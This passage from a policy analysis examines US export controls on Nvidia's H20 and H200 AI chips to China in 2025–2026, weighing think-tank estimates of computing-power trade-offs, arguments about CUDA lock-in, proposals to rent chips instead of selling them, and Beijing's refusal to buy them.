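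This distinction matters for the H20 because Nvidia had already built some of the chips it could not sell after April 2025, as its charge for unsold stock shows. Shipping those chips to China would take no further factory time. An American company might have wanted them at a low enough price, but missing out on them would be a much smaller loss than the letter describes.

For new H20s, the answer depends on the year. TSMC said in 2025 that its capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to high-bandwidth memory, had sold out into 2026. That supports the letter's argument. But CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that the most common limit on AI expansion in 2024 and 2025 was electricity for data centres, and that chip production became the tightest limit only in 2026. Egan wrote in July 2025 that new data centres in Virginia were waiting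 four to seven years for a grid connection. American companies might therefore have lacked the electricity to run some of the chips they gained from an H20 ban.

The evidence for 2026 is much better. When H200 sales to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved capacity at TSMC to its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, which OpenAI, Google and others had ordered. CNAS takes this as direct proof of the trade-off.

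Where production capacity is scarce, American buyers also lose more computing power than China gains. The Institute for Progress calculates that the memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s, so for each H200 sold to China, American buyers lose 1.7 times the processing performance that China receives. The relative loss of processing performance is greater for the H20. Two H20s use about as much processor silicon as one B200, so counting only that silicon, American buyers would give up about 7.6 times as much 8-bit speed as China gained, but the same amount of memory bandwidth.

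### The same method applied to stronger chips

In October 2025 the institute estimated the effect of selling the B30A, a proposed chip with half the performance of a B300 at about half the price. It assumed that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and China 167,000, and that the United States would keep three-quarters of the American chips not sold to China. With no exports and no smuggling, the US would then get 31 times as much new computing power as China. The Institute for Progress varied China's purchases, and also whether manufacturers could make extra chips to supply them:

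| Scenario for 2026 | US lead if manufacturers can make extra chips | US lead if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| No legal exports, 4% of chips smuggled | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| China buys 45% of all American companies' planned output | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

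The 26% is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The 45% assumes that Chinese companies would stockpile chips as they stockpiled chip-making equipment in 2024. The last row is extreme because it requires companies such as Google and Amazon to sell chips they normally only rent out.

Adding the April 2025 H20 order to the institute's baseline would cut the American lead from 31 times to about 24. That change is small compared with the B30A scenarios, but the institute's measure counts only processing performance and so misses the H20's larger effect on memory bandwidth. By a rough calculation made for this report, which assumes that all the American output is B300s and all the Chinese output is 910Cs, the order would cut the lead in memory bandwidth from about 15 times to about five.

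In December the Institute for Progress repeated the exercise for the H200. It now put the American lead without exports or smuggling at 21 to 49 times, a range rather than a single figure because Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers and the H200 cannot. The low figure applies if developers keep using 8-bit numbers, and the high one if they make full use of 4-bit numbers. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce the lead to between 1.3 and 4.0 times with 8-bit numbers, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times with 4-bit numbers. (The report's summary gives 1.2 as the lowest figure.) The institute assumed that China would spend as much as in the B30A scenarios but get only 70% as much computing power for its money. It also capped Chinese subsidies at $15 billion and assumed that some Blackwell chips would be smuggled in.

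The US government's January 2026 rule capped exports of each chip at half the number sold for use in the United States. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) assumed that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them to American users, which would allow 850,000 for China. Including a comparable AMD chip brought the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. If the government approved every type of chip that the rule newly allowed, the total could reach 2.3 million. The Institute for Progress put the cap at between 817,000 and one million chips, assuming that 75% of sales were American.

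Analysts agreed much less about how many chips China could make itself. CNAS averaged a SemiAnalysis forecast, in which memory supply limited production, with a higher one from Bloomberg. It estimated that China would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, and that the permitted imports would be more than double that. The Institute for Progress estimated that the imports would be about four times domestic production. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, calculated in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that sales at the cap would raise China's total processing power by over 250% from its projected 2026 baseline.

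Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's 2026 output alone as the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, which have the same processing speed as H200s. On that estimate, the permitted H200s would roughly match Huawei's production instead of being two to four times as large. Much of the difference comes from chips built with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, or with slower memory. A forecast based on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory leaves these chips out.

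## Whether selling would keep China dependent, and what happened

Supporters of the H20 sales argued that the United States would gain more from keeping Chinese developers on American chips than it would lose by giving them more computing power. They expected companies buying Nvidia chips now to keep needing them, which would slow Huawei's growth.

### The case for selling

The argument that sales would keep China dependent starts with CUDA, the software platform that developers use to program Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades adding libraries and tools to it. A company that has built its models on CUDA has to rewrite code and retrain engineers to move to another platform, such as Huawei's CANN. According to *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's review of Chinese commentary for CSET, Huang and Sacks later defended sales of the stronger H200 by saying that selling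 older chips would earn money for Nvidia and the government while keeping Chinese companies on American software.

Some Chinese commentators also believed in this lock-in. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, warned in a July 2025 interview that Nvidia uses CUDA to hold on to its customers. This is better evidence of lock-in than Nvidia's own sales argument, although the newspaper wants China to build its own software and so has reason to stress the danger.

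Nvidia also argued that lost sales would leave it less money for research, as Export Compliance Daily noted, and that controls would encourage other countries to design products without American technology. Huang was still making the case in April 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made the fullest version of the argument about Huawei in *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025). Brookings accepted that Huawei was already investing in AI chips but predicted that a shortage of American chips would make the company invest more, because it would have a larger market to win. Huawei also sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If its AI chips became nearly as good as Nvidia's, buyers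 there might choose Huawei for their data centres too. Brookings therefore recommended selling China capable chips, though not the best ones.

This is a sensible account of Huawei's incentives, but Brookings did not estimate how much extra investment a ban would cause, so it is hard to weigh that effect against the computing power China would gain from the sales. More customers also would not have quickly fixed Huawei's shortages of manufacturing capacity and high-bandwidth memory.

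### Chips as generators

CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (September 2025), which Just Security published in full, answers the dependence argument. It concedes that CUDA ties developers to Nvidia to some extent, but it compares chips to generators. A generator's manufacturer has no say in what the owner powers with it, and the owner can later add other generators or replace it. A utility company, by contrast, controls supply and price for as long as the customer stays connected.

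The H20's history supports the comparison. The US government stopped new shipments in April 2025, but Chinese companies were still running models on H20s already in China in August 2026. The comparison is weaker over a longer period, because AI chips go out of date within a few years. A company that wants to keep up has to buy again, and the seller can then refuse.

CNAS also pointed to American developers that had reduced their reliance on Nvidia. Anthropic first trained its Claude models on Nvidia chips, then moved most of its work to chips designed by Amazon and Google. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips. CNAS reasoned that if these companies could move away from Nvidia without political pressure, Chinese companies under pressure from Beijing probably could too.

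These cases show that good engineers can move away from CUDA, but they are weaker evidence on whether China has enough chips to switch to. Amazon and Google can have their chips made at TSMC, with the best available memory, while Huawei has lost legal access to both. Anthropic also switched from one American supplier to others, so it still depended on American chips.

Evidence from China suggests that developers can leave Nvidia more easily for inference than for training. DeepSeek was adapting its software to run its models on Chinese chips while still relying on American ones for training, according to Just Security. By 2026 it had optimised its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. But AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* reports that Chinese developers had used American hardware to train 100 of the 103 models they created in one year. This weakens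 the argument that selling the H20 would keep China dependent, because an inference chip would have tied Chinese companies to Nvidia mainly in the work where they could most easily switch.

Liza Tobin, who had signed the July letter for CNAS, was blunter in an August article with Matt Pottinger in The Free Press, titled "Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI". Two days later she discussed the revenue deal and its legality on a CNAS podcast, *Selling H20 Chips to China Will Come at a Cost* (2025).

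### Renting computing power

If the trouble with selling chips is that the seller loses control of them, one answer is to keep the chips and sell access. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), which appeared four days after Trump confirmed the revenue deal, proposed that American cloud companies do this. Chinese customers would send their work to the chips over the internet. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, listed several advantages:

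- The cloud company could cut off a customer at any time, for instance in a political crisis.
- It could check who its customers were and look for links to the Chinese military.
- Nvidia would earn money from selling the chips and the cloud company from renting them out.
- Each renewal would be a chance to negotiate, whereas a buyer of chips comes back only every three or four years.

Renting chips to Chinese developers gives the United States much more control than selling them, but it does not answer the objection that chip sales add computing power to Chinese AI. A rented chip can generate as much text, or do as much training, in an hour as a chip in Beijing. A Chinese developer that trains a model on rented chips keeps the model after the cloud company cuts off its access. And if Chinese officials distrust a supply of chips that Washington can stop, they have even more reason to distrust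 a service that it can switch off overnight.

Chinese companies rented a good deal of computing power anyway, much of it from data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that export rules did not cover providing computing power over the internet, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies could therefore rent Chinese customers access to chips that they would have needed a licence to ship to China.

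A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 ended much of that freedom. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, based on the chip's specifications. The limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres, so operators can't avoid it by spreading the chips across those sites. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

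BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips. Its rule differs somewhat from RAND's proposal. The rule seems to let cloud companies rent Nvidia chips installed in the United States to Chinese customers, because those chips are not exported. For data centres abroad, licensing could give Washington the kind of control RAND wanted, but only if BIS grants licences. The threshold also counts processing performance but not memory bandwidth, much like the chip rules whose limits the H20 had stayed below.

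### Allen's case that Beijing had already decided

Allen doubted that sales could change China's plans. On the August podcast in which he said Chinese AI companies wanted H20s, he pointed out that in 2020, before the United States restricted Nvidia's exports, Beijing had told its industry to stop using foreign technology within three years. He concluded that Chinese policy threatened Nvidia's business more than American controls did. He also compared H20 sales to selling computers to the Soviet space programme during the Cold War, which was illegal.

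Allen (2025) developed the argument in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his December testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Huawei's first Ascend 910, made by TSMC, came out in mid-2019, before Nvidia sold an AI chip made with the same generation of manufacturing technology. Huawei was preparing to profit from the order against foreign technology when the first Trump administration cut it off from TSMC in 2020. Without that cutoff, Allen had said on the podcast, Huawei would be a "much more significant threat to Nvidia".

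This history is good evidence that controls on manufacturing held Huawei back, but weaker evidence for banning the H20, because a government can stop Huawei from using advanced factories and still let Nvidia sell chips to Huawei's customers. Allen himself thought the controls on chip-making equipment were the most important.

His other examples came from industries that the United States had not restricted. It put no export controls on the equipment for making solar cells, yet China came to dominate both the cells and the equipment. Tesla opened a factory in Shanghai and bought over 95% of its parts locally, which helped build a supply chain that now serves its Chinese competitors. Many of Tesla's early employees in China went to work for those competitors.

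These examples count against the idea that open trade keeps Chinese competitors weak. But Tesla built cars in China and worked closely with Chinese suppliers, while TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a buyer of finished H20s learns much less about making them. Allen said he could not be certain that controls would have stopped China's rise in either industry. He thought the complexity of the technology mattered more. He cited a 2024 analysis in which Bernstein Research expected China to beat its targets for designing and manufacturing chips but perhaps miss those for chip-making equipment and materials.

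Allen also conceded that controls had increased China's desire for self-reliance, but denied that this desire alone had sped up progress. In April 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from American parts. He said this made a "massive impression" on Chinese leaders and helped justify their push for self-reliance. The memory chip maker YMTC then put more than 800 people to work full-time on removing American technology from its production, before any significant controls applied to it.

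The concession weakens his point about the 2020 order, which came before the limits on Nvidia's chips but after the ZTE case. Made in China 2025 supports his view better, because that 2015 industrial plan set goals for self-sufficiency in chips three years before the ZTE case. Controls probably strengthened an existing policy. By 2025 the fear of losing access was well established, and resuming sales of one chip was unlikely to remove it.

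Allen asked senators to imagine the United States offering China unlimited nuclear submarines. He argued that China would buy them, copy them and keep building its own. The comparison fits the Chinese government better than it fits companies such as Alibaba, which buy chips to run a business and might prefer Nvidia's for years if officials let them.

Allen's testimony quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, saying in July 2024 that money "has never been the problem" and that bans on advanced chips were. The H20 was then on sale in China, so Liang must have been complaining mainly about the lack of stronger chips. A Tencent executive's remark fits Allen's claim better, because he called the chip shortage the "most severe problem" in May 2025, a month after H20 sales stopped. The $16 billion of orders is stronger evidence of how badly those companies wanted the chips than either remark.

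### Beijing discourages H20 purchases

In July 2025, the month Washington said sales could resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways to track the chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. In August, People's Daily asked how China could trust the company without convincing proof.

Chinese authorities told AI companies not to buy H20s, citing security, and Nvidia stopped making them. By September there were reports of a ban on Nvidia chips, which Allen discussed on another episode of his podcast, *Is China Done with Nvidia's AI Chips?*. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) says Nvidia never sold any H20s after the reversal. This is slightly overstated, because Nvidia told investors in November 2025 that it had sold about $50 million worth in the previous quarter. At $12,000 each, that would be around 4,000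 chips, compared with 1.33 million in the April estimate.

Little of the extra computing power that the letter's signatories had feared therefore reached China, but only because Beijing refused the chips. Chinese engineers' attachment to Nvidia's CUDA software did not decide the outcome, because the government could overrule their employers. But the refusal does not show that the attachment was weak. Wang and Delach found Chinese writers who opposed Nvidia chips partly because they thought the software would lock developers in.

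Supporters of selling could reply that Washington ruined its own strategy. Its halt to H20 sales in April 2025 came without warning and left companies that had planned around the chip exposed. Chinese commentators cited this as a reason to refuse the H200 as well. Steady sales from 2022 onwards might have kept China more dependent, but events after August 2025 can't settle that, because by then few people in Beijing expected steady sales.

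### The H200, approved and mostly refused

In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a much better chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The January 2026 rule set out the conditions. Administration officials said the policy would raise American companies' market share while keeping the best hardware at home, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026).

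Beijing restricted purchases of the H200 without banning them. Wang and Delach report that it authorised 400,000 for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and considered requiring buyers to take a quota of Chinese chips with every order. The approvals did not lead to purchases at first. The US State Department was also slowing sales by pressing for tighter conditions. As of mid-May, Chinese companies had not bought any H200s, according to Brookings.

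The first H200 deliveries came in August, under import licences that China granted case by case. Washington had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

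On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The sales show that Brookings was premature in June when it said American companies had "exactly zero" share of the Chinese market, though it was right that their share was shrinking.

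CSET's Jacob Feldgoise explained Beijing's refusals much as Allen would have. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports his view that China would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. CSET had played a smaller part in the H20 dispute than the other think tanks. It lists comments that Feldgoise gave Bloomberg on the revenue deal and that Helen Toner gave Foreign Policy on the April restrictions, but it does not appear to have published its own estimate of how much computing power the H20 would add.

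Brookings opposed the controls, but one of its examples supports Allen's argument. In the early 2000s China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic payments market, accepting worse service while its own company, UnionPay, caught up. Mastercard got a licence only in 2020. No American export control caused that policy, so Beijing may well have treated AI chips the same way under any American policy.

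### Where dependence stood in December 2026

China still had not replaced Nvidia. Every leading Chinese model showed signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad, according to Technopolis News. Three unnamed people told Reuters that Chinese companies were trying in November to reserve rented Nvidia capacity overseas before the rules tightened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

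It is harder to say how much of China's AI computing depends on such rentals. Brookings thought the amount was marginal. But the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. Some of that revenue might come from customers with no link to China, since the rule also requires licences for chip exports to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. Even so, a forecast that large is hard to reconcile with Brookings's view.

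Chinese developers still wanted Nvidia chips years after controls began, which partly supports the case for selling. But the United States was restricting sales during that time, so this demand is not evidence that selling creates demand. The demand also did not slow the effort to replace Nvidia. According to Wang and Delach, Beijing was offering as much as $70 billion in support for Chinese chipmaking. It had also told data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*.

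Officials had also reportedly told Chinese AI companies to use domestic chips for inference, while considering H200s for advanced research. Inference was the H20's main use, so even if Washington had never interrupted the sales, the H20 would have been among the first American chips Beijing tried to replace.
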